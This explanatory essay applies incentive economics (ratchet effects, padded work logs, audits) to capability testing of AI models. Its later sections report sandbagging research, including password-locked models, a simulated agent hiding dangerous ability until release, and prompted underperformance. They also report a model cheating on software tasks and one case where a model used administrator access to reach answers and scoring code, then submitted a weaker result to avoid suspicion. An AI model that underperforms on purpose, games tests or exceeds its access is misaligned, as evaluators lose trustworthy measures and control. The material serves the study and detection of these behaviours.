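Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when the benefits of such uncertainty outweigh its drawbacks. An agent has two tasks, and only the agent knows which one is easier for them. The principal wants a reasonable amount of work on both, can measure each with some error, and pays a fixed rate for each unit of measured work.

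Suppose a technician spends her afternoons installing new printers and servicing old ones. An hour of the task she dislikes tires her as much as 1.25 hours of the easier task. Let *E* be her hours on the easier task plus 1.25 times her hours on the task she dislikes, and let her effort cost her $2.50 × *E*². If the company pays $20 an hour for either task, she does four hours of the easier task and none of the other.

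The company could pay more for the harder task if it knew which one that was. It could also offer two pay packages, one favouring installation and the other servicing, and let her choose. But she would choose the package that paid more for the task she already preferred, and do only that task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no such menu can get both types of agent to work on both tasks.

Now suppose the company announces that it will toss a coin at the end of the day and pay $45 an hour for one task and nothing for the other. If she spends the afternoon on installations, she has an even chance of getting nothing for it. She can protect herself by doing some of each. How far she evens out her hours depends on how much she dislikes risk. With these rates, the gap between her hours on the two tasks is

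ln(1.25) / (45 × *r*)

where *r* measures her dislike of risk. At *r* = 0.01 she would take about $18 for certain instead of an even chance of $40 or nothing. At *r* = 0.0025 she would want $19.50.

The second-to-last column in the table below shows what her work is worth to the company if the company gives three times as much weight to whichever task she does less of. A value of 1 is what one hour on each task is worth.

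| Scheme | Hours on easier task | Hours on harder task | Value to the company | Extra pay for bearing the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 an hour for both tasks | 4.00 | 0 | 1.00 | $0 |
| Coin toss, cautious technician (*r* = 0.01) | 2.05 | 1.56 | 1.68 | $0.62 |
| Coin toss, bolder technician (*r* = 0.0025) | 2.88 | 0.90 | 1.39 | $2.48 |

The cautious technician needs less compensation for the risk because she has nearly evened out her hours, so the coin makes little difference to her pay. These figures leave out errors in measuring the work. Those errors weaken the case for the coin toss, because paying for one task at a time makes her pay depend more on the error in a single measure.

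Ederer and colleagues find that the coin toss can beat open terms only if the agent knows something about the tasks that the company doesn't, she dislikes risk enough to spread her effort, and the company values balance more than she minds the harder task. If any of these conditions fails, the company would pay her for the risk and get too little in return. The coin toss does best when the agent only slightly prefers one task, strongly dislikes risk, and faces measurement errors that are small or affect both tasks alike. In the extreme cases, the company does almost as well as if it knew which task she found easier.

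They compare the coin toss only with schemes that pay a constant rate per unit. A more complicated contract, published in full, could in principle do better, but they argue that it would be hard to write and hard for the agent to understand. The coin toss also does nothing about entries that an agent can falsify equally easily for both tasks.

**Uncertainty and fear of the ratchet.** The agent in this model works for only one period, so she has no later target to protect. In a longer relationship, the same uncertainty might well encourage downplaying, though Ederer and colleagues do not test this. A technician who cannot predict how the company will weigh her results may find it hard to tell whether it is using last quarter's good log against her. If the company has cut rates before, she will probably suspect that it is.

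The risk seems greatest when managers choose the weights. Ederer and colleagues report that letting the manager choose the pay schedule after seeing the results can work even better than choosing it by coin flip. The worker expects the manager to pick the schedule that pays less for whatever she did most of, so she balances her work more carefully. But a technician who fears the ratchet already expects her manager to penalize good results, and this arrangement would confirm that expectation.

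Bevan and Hood's version of uncertainty avoids some of this by making the procedure public in advance and the details public afterwards, as in a lottery with known rules and unpredictable numbers. The company could publish the two pay schedules, promise in the same document not to use the results to set later targets, and toss the coin in front of the technicians.

### When a more precise measure reveals less

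A company worried about padding may decide to measure performance more precisely. Two theoretical papers describe conditions under which more precise measurement leaves the company knowing less, because weak agents respond by working harder on their results.

In *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021), the principal is an investor and the agent is a start-up that may or may not be worth backing. The investor watches a stream of noisy reports, such as user numbers, and can withdraw whenever an opportunity arises. A good start-up produces good reports naturally, but a bad one can imitate them at a cost, for instance by attracting users with unprofitable discounts.

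A bad start-up that cares enough about the future inflates its reports most when the investor is about to leave. In one numerical example, it doesn't inflate them while the investor thinks there is less than about a 20 per cent chance that it is bad. Above that, it inflates them more and more until the chance reaches 57 per cent, when the investor starts looking to leave. It stops inflating them altogether at 63 per cent. Reported performance can therefore rise just before a collapse. Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues suggest that this may help explain impressive reports from companies such as Theranos, the blood-testing firm, shortly before investors withdrew.

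When the investor has frequent chances to leave, it does best with reports of intermediate precision. It would learn nothing from reports that were pure noise. If reports were almost perfectly precise, a bad start-up that didn't inflate them would be exposed at once, so it would inflate them nearly all the time. The investor would expect this and learn almost nothing. When chances to leave are rare, the start-up has less to fear from a poor report and inflates less, so greater precision helps the investor. A principal who reviews results less often may therefore receive less inflated reports.

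As both sides become very patient, the investor stops learning anything useful from the reports. Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues call this a form of the ratchet effect, because the principal can't promise not to use what it learns against the agent. But their agent hides weakness, unlike a technician who hides strength by stopping at 8 repairs. A principal that can't make that promise may get inflated results from some people and deflated ones from others.

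*Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) studies a single decision to approve or reject someone. Suppose the printer company gives technicians a test, and passing is worth $1,000 to them. Studying for it costs a qualified technician the equivalent of $600 in effort and an unqualified one $900, but it teaches neither anything useful.

| Test | What studying does to the chance of passing | What that is worth | Who studies | Who passes |
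|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Raises it from 10% to 90% | $800 | Qualified technicians | 90% of the qualified, 10% of the unqualified |
| Precise | Raises it from 0% to 100% | $1,000 | Everyone | Everyone |

With these invented numbers, the precise test is useless. In Si and Zhou's model, which has a continuous range of ability, precision helps at first because fewer people pass or fail by luck. Once luck has little effect on the results, more precision mainly makes more unqualified people think studying is worth the effort.

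The company could make the precise test work by raising the pass mark, so that reaching it cost a qualified technician $700 and an unqualified one $1,050. Only the qualified would then study. But the mark would be hard to keep there, because a technician who just missed it would very probably be qualified and unlucky, and the company would be tempted to let her through. If technicians expect that, the real pass mark is lower, and some unqualified people start studying again. Si and Zhou prove that greater precision always helps a principal that can commit to its standard in advance.

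They also find that the problem need not arise when the reward rises steadily with estimated ability instead of jumping at a pass mark. A payment for each repair should therefore be safer in this respect than a large bonus for reaching a threshold. Neither paper includes data, so it is still unknown how often real tests are precise enough for this to matter.

### Remedies against both problems

In this table, "helps" means the remedy reduces the behaviour in the column heading. Most of the manipulation entries are based on reasoning about incentives rather than direct evidence.

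| Remedy | Downplaying | Rule manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the target for a stated period | Helps: a good result can't raise the target | Harms: a false result can't raise it either, and agents have time to find gaps |
| Pay more for each extra unit | Helps if the target is fixed, but little if it moves | Harms: a false unit earns more too |
| Base targets on other people's results | Helps, unless they agree to slow down | Harms: one person's padding raises the target for honest colleagues |
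| Move people before resetting targets | Helps if they were hiding how easy the job is | Harms: a successor has to meet the inflated target |
| Make it easier for able agents to leave | Helps: a strong record attracts offers | Harms if rivals rely on a record that agents can pad |
| Pay for accurate forecasts | Helps if forecasts stay out of later targets | Harms: an agent who falls short of her forecast can pad the result to avoid a penalty |
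| Reward prompt disclosure | Helps: waiting gains nothing | Neutral if the principal can test the discovery, otherwise harms |
| Keep the weights uncertain | Probably harms, if agents fear how the principal will use its discretion | Helps if agents dislike risk and can't pad every measure |
| Add a second measure | Neutral if it stays out of later targets | Helps if it captures what the first one misses |
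| Check records at random | Neutral, unless auditors also report spare capacity | Helps if the penalty is large enough |
| Commit to a demanding pass mark | Helps if it stops the mark rising after good results | Helps: fewer weak agents find it worth imitating strong ones |

Few of these work against both problems at once, so a scheme will usually need at least two.

### Redesigning the technician's scheme

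Suppose the technician gets a fixed bonus of $20 for each day she logs at least 8 repairs, plus $12 for each repair above 8. As before, her ninth repair takes effort she values at $2.50 and her tenth $5.50. At present the company raises her target after each quarter to whatever she has been logging, and nobody checks the log. It could replace this with the following terms.

- **Target.** It stays at 8 for two years, and so do the two rates of pay. The contract covers new staff and transfers, and says how the company will count repairs on new models of printer.
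- **Second measure.** The company's telephone system records customers who call again about the same fault within 30 days. About one repair in 20 normally leads to such a call. The technician loses $12 for each call beyond that rate. If rushing a job saves effort worth $2 but makes another call 50 percentage points more likely, it costs her $6 on average.
- **Audits.** At the end of each day, after she has handed in her log, the office rolls a ten-sided die. If it shows zero, someone telephones all of that day's customers and asks which printers she repaired.
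- **Penalty.** The company pays the fixed bonus at the end of the quarter. If an audit finds a split entry, she loses the whole quarter's bonus, which is $1,200 for 60 working days, and the false payments for that day. The company then checks all her entries until the quarter ends.

The next table compares three ways of working over the first two quarters. An honest technician does 10 repairs a day and logs 10. A technician who holds back does 8 a day in the first quarter and 10 in the second. A technician who splits jobs does 8 a day but logs 12 in both quarters. The figures subtract the effort of any repairs beyond the eighth each day, ignore discounting, and assume that splitting an entry takes no effort.

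| What the technician does | Present scheme | Fixed target only | Fixed target with audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | $2,880 | $4,320 | **$4,320** |
| Holds back | **$3,360** | $3,360 | $3,360 |
| Splits jobs | **$5,280** | **$8,160** | about $870 |

Under the present scheme, holding back is worth $480 more than honest work, and splitting jobs is worth more than either. Fixing the target makes honest work better than holding back, but it also raises the payoff from splitting by more than half. A manager who made only this change might see the logged count rise from 8 to 12 and think the reform had worked.

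The audits change this because each day of splitting puts a quarter's bonus at risk. If she adds four false entries, she has a nine in ten chance of keeping $48 and a one in ten chance of losing $1,200, so she loses $76.80 on average. The same calculation gives the lowest audit rate that would deter her:

48 / (48 + 1,200) = 3.8 per cent

That is about one day in 26. The company should check more often than that, because customers forget things and the calls will miss some splitting. If the calls catch it only half the time, auditing one day in ten is equivalent to auditing one in twenty with no misses, which is still enough. The company should also check any day with more than 14 entries, since a technician who invented 20 repairs in one day would gain more than the penalty could take away. With ten customers a day and about six audited days a quarter, the company would make roughly 60 calls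 per technician each quarter.

Setting the next target at the end of the two years needs as much care as setting the first. Suppose the company planned to base the next two-year target on her log from the final quarter. By stopping at 8 in that quarter, she would give up $16 a day for 60 days, or $960. If this kept her target at 8 instead of 10, she would gain $24 a day for the next 480 working days, or $11,520. The longer the new target stays fixed, the more she gains by holding back in that quarter. The company should therefore base the new target on technicians in other districts, and use only days it has audited, so that padding in those districts doesn't raise her target.

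Two years is also long enough for technicians to find gaps in the rules that nobody anticipated. The company can keep the right to change how it counts a repair, as long as 10 honest repairs a day still earn the same pay. It should tell its auditors to report only whether each entry matches a repaired printer. If they also report that a technician had finished by three o'clock, and a manager uses that to set her next target, she will learn to slow down and finish at five.

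Some honest technicians will fail an audit. An office manager may not know that two printers broke down on the same morning, or may remember only one visit. Before taking $1,200 from anyone, the company should send somebody to look at the machines.

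## Applying the steps to capability tests of AI models

AI developers test new models for abilities that could do harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. The evaluator is the principal, and the score is the measure. A high score can lead the developer to add safeguards or restrict who may use the model, much as the California law made exhaust controls compulsory once enough devices had passed a test.

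### Who gains from a low score

A developer that reports a dangerous ability in its model may have to pay for extra security, delay a release or accept outside supervision. It could avoid this by training the model to fail a regulator's tests. An easier way would be to put little effort into testing, since poor instructions and too few attempts will produce a low score without anyone lying. If the regulator relies on the developer's own reports, the developer could also withhold a high score.

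*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) mentions deliberate training of this kind as a risk. It adds that a developer could cause the same problem by accident, for instance by trying to remove a dangerous ability but only suppressing it.

Developers also want to look capable, because customers and investors pay for ability. That motive is strong for tests of coding or mathematics and probably weak for tests of weapons knowledge. For tests of hacking, it falls somewhere in between, since hacking skill also helps defenders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems, and that the company therefore gave it only to a limited group of partners. Anthropic publicised this dangerous ability even though it had decided against a general release.

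Training can give an AI model consistent tendencies, and instructions can give it an aim, even though it earns no money and nobody has settled whether it can want anything. If a high score would lead the developer to retrain the model in a way that frustrates its aim, a low score serves that aim. To underperform deliberately, the model would also have to recognise the test, know the consequences of its score and be able to fail convincingly.

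*Propensities Please* (2026) sets up such a case. The model's standing instructions give it the goal of helping as many users as possible. They say that a high score on a dangerous-capability test would lead to changes that stop it from pursuing this goal, and they tell it to underperform secretly. The model then gets data-analysis questions, either plain or with a note saying that it has already answered ten correctly and that any model with more than ten correct answers will lose the ability. The note resembles Cardella and Depew's limit of 29 letters, and the plain questions serve as the comparison group. But because the instructions tell the model to underperform, the test can't show whether the goal alone would lead it to do so.

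### Sorting the errors

In 2024, Teun van der Weij and colleagues defined sandbagging in AI as strategic underperformance on an evaluation. They limited the term to capability tests, which measure whether a model can do something, and excluded alignment tests, which measure whether it would.

| | The model appears worse than it is | The model appears better than it is |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability test** | Sandbagging, by the developer or the model | Memorised questions, or exploited flaws in the scoring |
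| **Alignment test** | Left undefined | A badly behaved model passes as a well-behaved one |

The row for capability tests contains downplaying and rule manipulation. The word "strategic" excludes accidents, such as a model that picks wrong answers because its training data contained many of them.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) recounts that van der Weij and colleagues also ran experiments in 2024, showing that leading models could follow an instruction to do badly on dangerous subjects while keeping up their general performance. These experiments are now mostly of historical interest, because they tested models that were told to underperform and that developers have since replaced with much more capable ones.

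Much of the later research also uses models that were instructed or trained to underperform. This is a sensible way to test detection methods, because the researchers know which models are underperforming, but it provides little evidence of how often a model would underperform without such instructions or training.

### Trading a high score against survival

In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) calculate what a model should do if evaluators will remove it for looking too dangerous. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with uncertain payoffs. In this version, the agent must also keep its total payoff below a limit.

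The test has 50 tasks. In each, the agent chooses one of five actions and receives a danger score from 0 to 90. The most dangerous action scores 78.4 on average and the mildest 2.4. The agent values these scores for their own sake. If its total reaches a threshold, the evaluators remove it and it loses everything it has gained. If the total stays below the threshold for all 50 tasks, they release the agent, and it can take the most dangerous action unsupervised for a fixed number of further steps.

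Suppose the threshold is 200 and release brings 100 further steps. An agent that always took the most dangerous action would usually reach the threshold on its third task. An agent that stays below the threshold earns less than 200 during the test, while release is worth 100 × 78.4, or 7,840. The agent therefore does best by choosing mild actions for almost the whole test.

Dyer and colleagues derive a general condition for an agent close to the threshold. Rearranged, it says that the agent should take the safest action if

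*β*(*h* + *T′μ*) ≥ *ε*

Here *β* is the least that the safest action adds to the agent's chance of surviving, *h* is the agent's total so far, and *T′μ* is the value of release, the number of later steps times the average payoff per step. On the other side, *ε* is the most the agent could gain during the test by acting more boldly. The technician makes the same comparison when she weighs today's lost pay against next quarter's target.

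In simulations with a lenient threshold of 1,000, the agent took the most dangerous action for roughly the first five to ten tasks and then switched mainly to milder ones. With a threshold of 200, it switched sooner and held back more.

Dyer and colleagues then tried to distinguish such agents from harmless ones using only the scores. For each run, they compared how probable the scores would be if the agent were playing for survival with how probable they would be if it always took the mildest action. This method separated the two kinds of agent almost perfectly at a threshold of 500, because the agent playing for survival still gave some dangerous answers. At a threshold of 100, the method was almost useless, even when release brought only 100 further steps.

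A strict threshold therefore makes an agent hide more and makes the hiding harder to see. Under the scores Dyer and colleagues assume, an agent that always took the mildest action would average 120 over the 50 tasks, so a threshold of 100 would also remove more than half of the harmless agents. They suggest keeping the agent from knowing how strict the threshold is and how much freedom it would have after release.

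This is theory and simulation, with no language model involved. It also assumes that the agent loses something by giving mild answers. A model that aimed only to be released would lose nothing by giving them, so it would have no reason to give any dangerous answers.

### An auditing game

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested detection on real models with partners from FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. It had trained two of them to score low on some tests unless the input contained a password, and the other three were honest. A second team had to work out which models were holding back, while the first team tried to make that difficult. The password let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. Taylor and colleagues report these results:

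| | Without training the models | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Underperforming models identified | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Honest models cleared | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Correct in total | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. In the first phase, the investigators were confident that only one model was fit for release, but that model was one of the two that were holding back. They had relied mainly on reading the models' answers and trying different instructions. Measurements of the model's internal activity pointed to deception, but the investigators didn't trust them enough to act on them.

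In the second phase, the investigators trained each suspect model repeatedly on a record of a stronger model solving one test question, then ran the test again. One underperforming model's scores rose so much that the investigators correctly identified it. They ran out of time to train the other underperforming model on the hacking challenges where it held back. When the researchers did so after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

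The likely reason is that the models already had the ability and had only learned to withhold it under certain conditions. A single example could hardly teach a model general programming or chemistry, but it could be enough to undo a learned habit of giving poor answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that ability may be easier to restore in models with a password than in models that underperform because of their own goals.

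Honest models also improved. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the ordinary model used for comparison gained 10 on a set of reasoning problems. Honest models may also do less than their best at first, because an example can show them a better method or a clearer way to set out an answer. The investigators also kept whichever trained version improved the most, which would favour lucky scores. The false alarm affected their verdict, because they continued to suspect the honest model that had improved on the science questions.

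The size of a gain was also a poor measure of how much a model had been hiding. On the hacking challenges, the password raised the second underperforming model's score by only 13 points, while the demonstration raised it by about 35.

Training brought most models close to a perfect score at tic-tac-toe. The computer opponent always replied in the same way, so a model could succeed by repeating the moves it had seen. This makes the gain closer to rule manipulation than to recovered ability.

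A developer that wants to know what a model could do in the wrong hands should count the gains that honest models make from training, because anyone able to train the model could get the same improvement. Someone trying to show that a model has deceived its testers should leave those gains out, since they occur without deception. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training for removing possible underperformance, but are more cautious about using it for detection. Their game had a single team of investigators and used tests with clear right answers, so they give no general detection rate.

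Asking a model whether it is sandbagging is an unreliable check. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. The answers wrongly suggested sandbagging on 3 questions for Llama 3.3 70B and on 6 for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, studied the internal activity of four models when they answered honestly and when they followed prompts to answer badly. Attention heads are small components that pass information between words, and in these models some groups of heads tend to be active together. The links within these groups weakened in every model when it underperformed. Switching off the heads that had lost the most links recovered more of the missing performance than switching off randomly chosen heads, and lowered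 honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. This method avoids teaching the model from an example, but the researchers first needed to observe each model answering honestly, and an evaluator may not know when an unfamiliar model is doing that.

### Wrong answers by position

Cacioli tested three small language models with the clinicians' check for below-chance scores. He told the models to underperform and gave each one 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. Guessing would get about 50 right in each subject, and a score of about 30 or lower would have been convincing evidence that a model was avoiding correct answers.

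None of the 12 scores was below chance, and the lowest was 78. Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, did worse, but by favouring the middle of the list. Almost 58 per cent of its answers were E or F, wherever the correct answer was.

When instructed instead to pick the least likely answer, the other two models scored as low as 2.4 and 3.0 per cent. They therefore had enough knowledge to avoid correct answers, but didn't use it to do so when instructed to do badly.

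The preference for the middle might have come from the order of the options in the test. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli rotated the options and ran the test again. Llama-3-8B chose E for 51 per cent of questions before the rotation and 50 per cent after it. It was right 72.1 per cent of the time when the correct answer was E, and 4.3 per cent when it was A. When answering honestly, it scored 38.0 per cent.

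The preference was only a tendency. Before the experiment, Cacioli had set a stricter test that required the model to choose the same letter for more than half the questions after rotation. It did so for 37.3 per cent, which he reports as ambiguous. A sudden preference for certain positions may still be a useful warning sign, but he found it in one small model under an explicit instruction. Nobody knows how often it would appear in an honest model under pressure.

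Larger models can apparently avoid correct answers when the questions are easy. In *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, Chaudhary (2026) gave three models from 2024 a document before a test, warning in one version that low scores would lead to the removal of abilities and in another that high scores would. A simple warning against high scores had little effect, so another AI model rewrote it over several rounds to lower the scores as far as possible. The table shows the percentage of correct answers under the warning against low scores and then under the rewritten warning.

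| Model | Arithmetic | Word problems | Science questions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.8 → 26.5 | 94.7 → 17.5 | 80.3 → 57.3 | 87.2 → 86.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.8 → 4.0 | 93.2 → 39.8 | 81.8 → 68.2 | 82.9 → 54.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.2 → 8.3 | 96.0 → 23.2 | 73.5 → 33.3 | 86.6 → 0.0 |

The arithmetic questions were multiple-choice. If they had four options, guessing would score 25 per cent on average, so 4 per cent is the sort of below-chance score Cacioli was looking for.

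Coding performance held up under the pressure in only one of the three models. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost 0.6 points, while Llama 3.3 70B failed every task. GPT-4o-mini often wrote that it would introduce a particular fault but then submitted working code. Chaudhary suggests that underperformance depends on how easily a model can replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and on a multiple-choice question it only has to pick another letter. That can't be the whole explanation, because the science questions were also multiple-choice and the models underperformed less on them.

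Chaudhary also argues that the models were reasoning about their own survival and not simply obeying the document. When he replaced the written reasoning behind 2,419 wrong answers with reasoning from the honest test, 99.3 per cent of the answers became correct. But reasoning that leads to the right answer would probably correct a wrong one whatever its cause, so the result does not show why the models answered wrongly.

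### When cheating hides the true score

Rule manipulation can make ability just as hard to measure. In June 2026, METR, an independent tester of AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. Its main measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. On its standard test set-up, METR detected a higher rate of cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested (METR, 2026).

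The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives the lowest and highest estimates, and R&D World gives the middle one.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 |
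| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to finish the task honestly. Similarly, a technician who splits 8 repairs into 12 entries may be capable of 10, and correcting her log to 8 would not reveal that. Discarding the runs with cheating removed much of the evidence on the longest tasks. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post because METR had used confidential information, so the developer had some control over what outsiders learned.

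### Looking for unprompted cases

Anthropic checked its tests of Claude Mythos Preview for deliberate underperformance. Another Anthropic model graded 1,000 transcripts for warning signs, and a researcher reviewed the 20 it flagged. Anthropic classified one as possible sandbagging.

In that transcript, the task was to train a model to make predictions. Mythos Preview used administrator access to find the correct answers and the scoring code, and built several solutions from them, with errors of almost zero, 0.89 and 3.71. The task was pass or fail, and in its reasoning the model described all three as good enough. It submitted the solution with an error of 0.89, after writing that a perfect result might look suspicious.

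This mixed both behaviours, since the model obtained an unfair result and then deliberately chose a weaker one. Anthropic says it is "not a central example" of sandbagging, because the model's stated motive was to avoid suspicion of cheating rather than to look less able. That seems right if the written reasoning reflected the model's real motive. Similarly, a technician who invents two repairs instead of ten, because ten would attract an auditor, is padding her log carefully rather than trying to keep her target low.

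Other flagged transcripts show why a low score alone is weak evidence that a model is downplaying its performance. In four, the model found a way to cheat, decided against it on ethical grounds and submitted an answer that scored lower, sometimes zero. In another, it refused to help with a request involving drug synthesis.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that monitoring of a later model, Mythos 5.1, had found no sandbagging. Both results are mildly reassuring, but they come from the developer, and the auditing game showed that a model can underperform without leaving signs that investigators recognise. Niyigaba and colleagues cite 2024 research by Meinke and colleagues in which models held back in controlled settings without an explicit instruction to do so. This doesn't show that a model would hold back unprompted in an ordinary capability test.

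### Which remedies carry over

Most of the economic remedies apply more naturally to the developer than to the model.

| Remedy | Developer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Promise not to use a high score against the agent | Only partly, because safeguards are the purpose of the test | Assumes the model has an aim to protect and believes the promise |
| Reward the agent for revealing its ability | Carries over, for example as faster approval after prompt disclosure | Assumes the model values the reward |
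| Let the agent take its ability elsewhere | Customers already reward general ability, but probably not dangerous ability | Does not apply |
| Base the duty on something other than the agent's own score | Carries over | Carries over if the model knows about the change and has a reason to respond |
| Keep the threshold uncertain | Difficult if the law requires published thresholds | May help if the model is reasoning about the threshold |
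| Have somebody else do the measuring | Carries over | Does not remove the model's reason to hold back |

A regulator could base some duties on the computing power a developer uses for training. Failing a test would not reduce these duties, but some harmless models would face them too. A regulator could also pay outside testers for every serious ability they find that the developer missed. The testers would then have a reason to expose such abilities, like the independent manufacturers who hoped to profit from California's approval of their exhaust devices. As with the technician's log, outside testing would work better with random checks and a penalty for concealing results.

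Unlike an employer, an evaluator can run identical copies of a model and tell only some of them that a high score has consequences. A gap in scores between the informed and uninformed copies would be much easier to interpret than a gap between two groups of technicians, because technicians differ in ability and talk to each other. If both groups of copies do equally well, however, the model may have ignored the warning, or it may have recognised both versions as tests and held back in both.

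The evaluator can also train the model on a correct demonstration, which requires no promise or reward and no assumptions about the model's preferences. The evaluator still needs to check for rule manipulation. In the tic-tac-toe test, an opponent that varied its replies would have shown whether the trained models could play the game or were only repeating moves from the demonstration.
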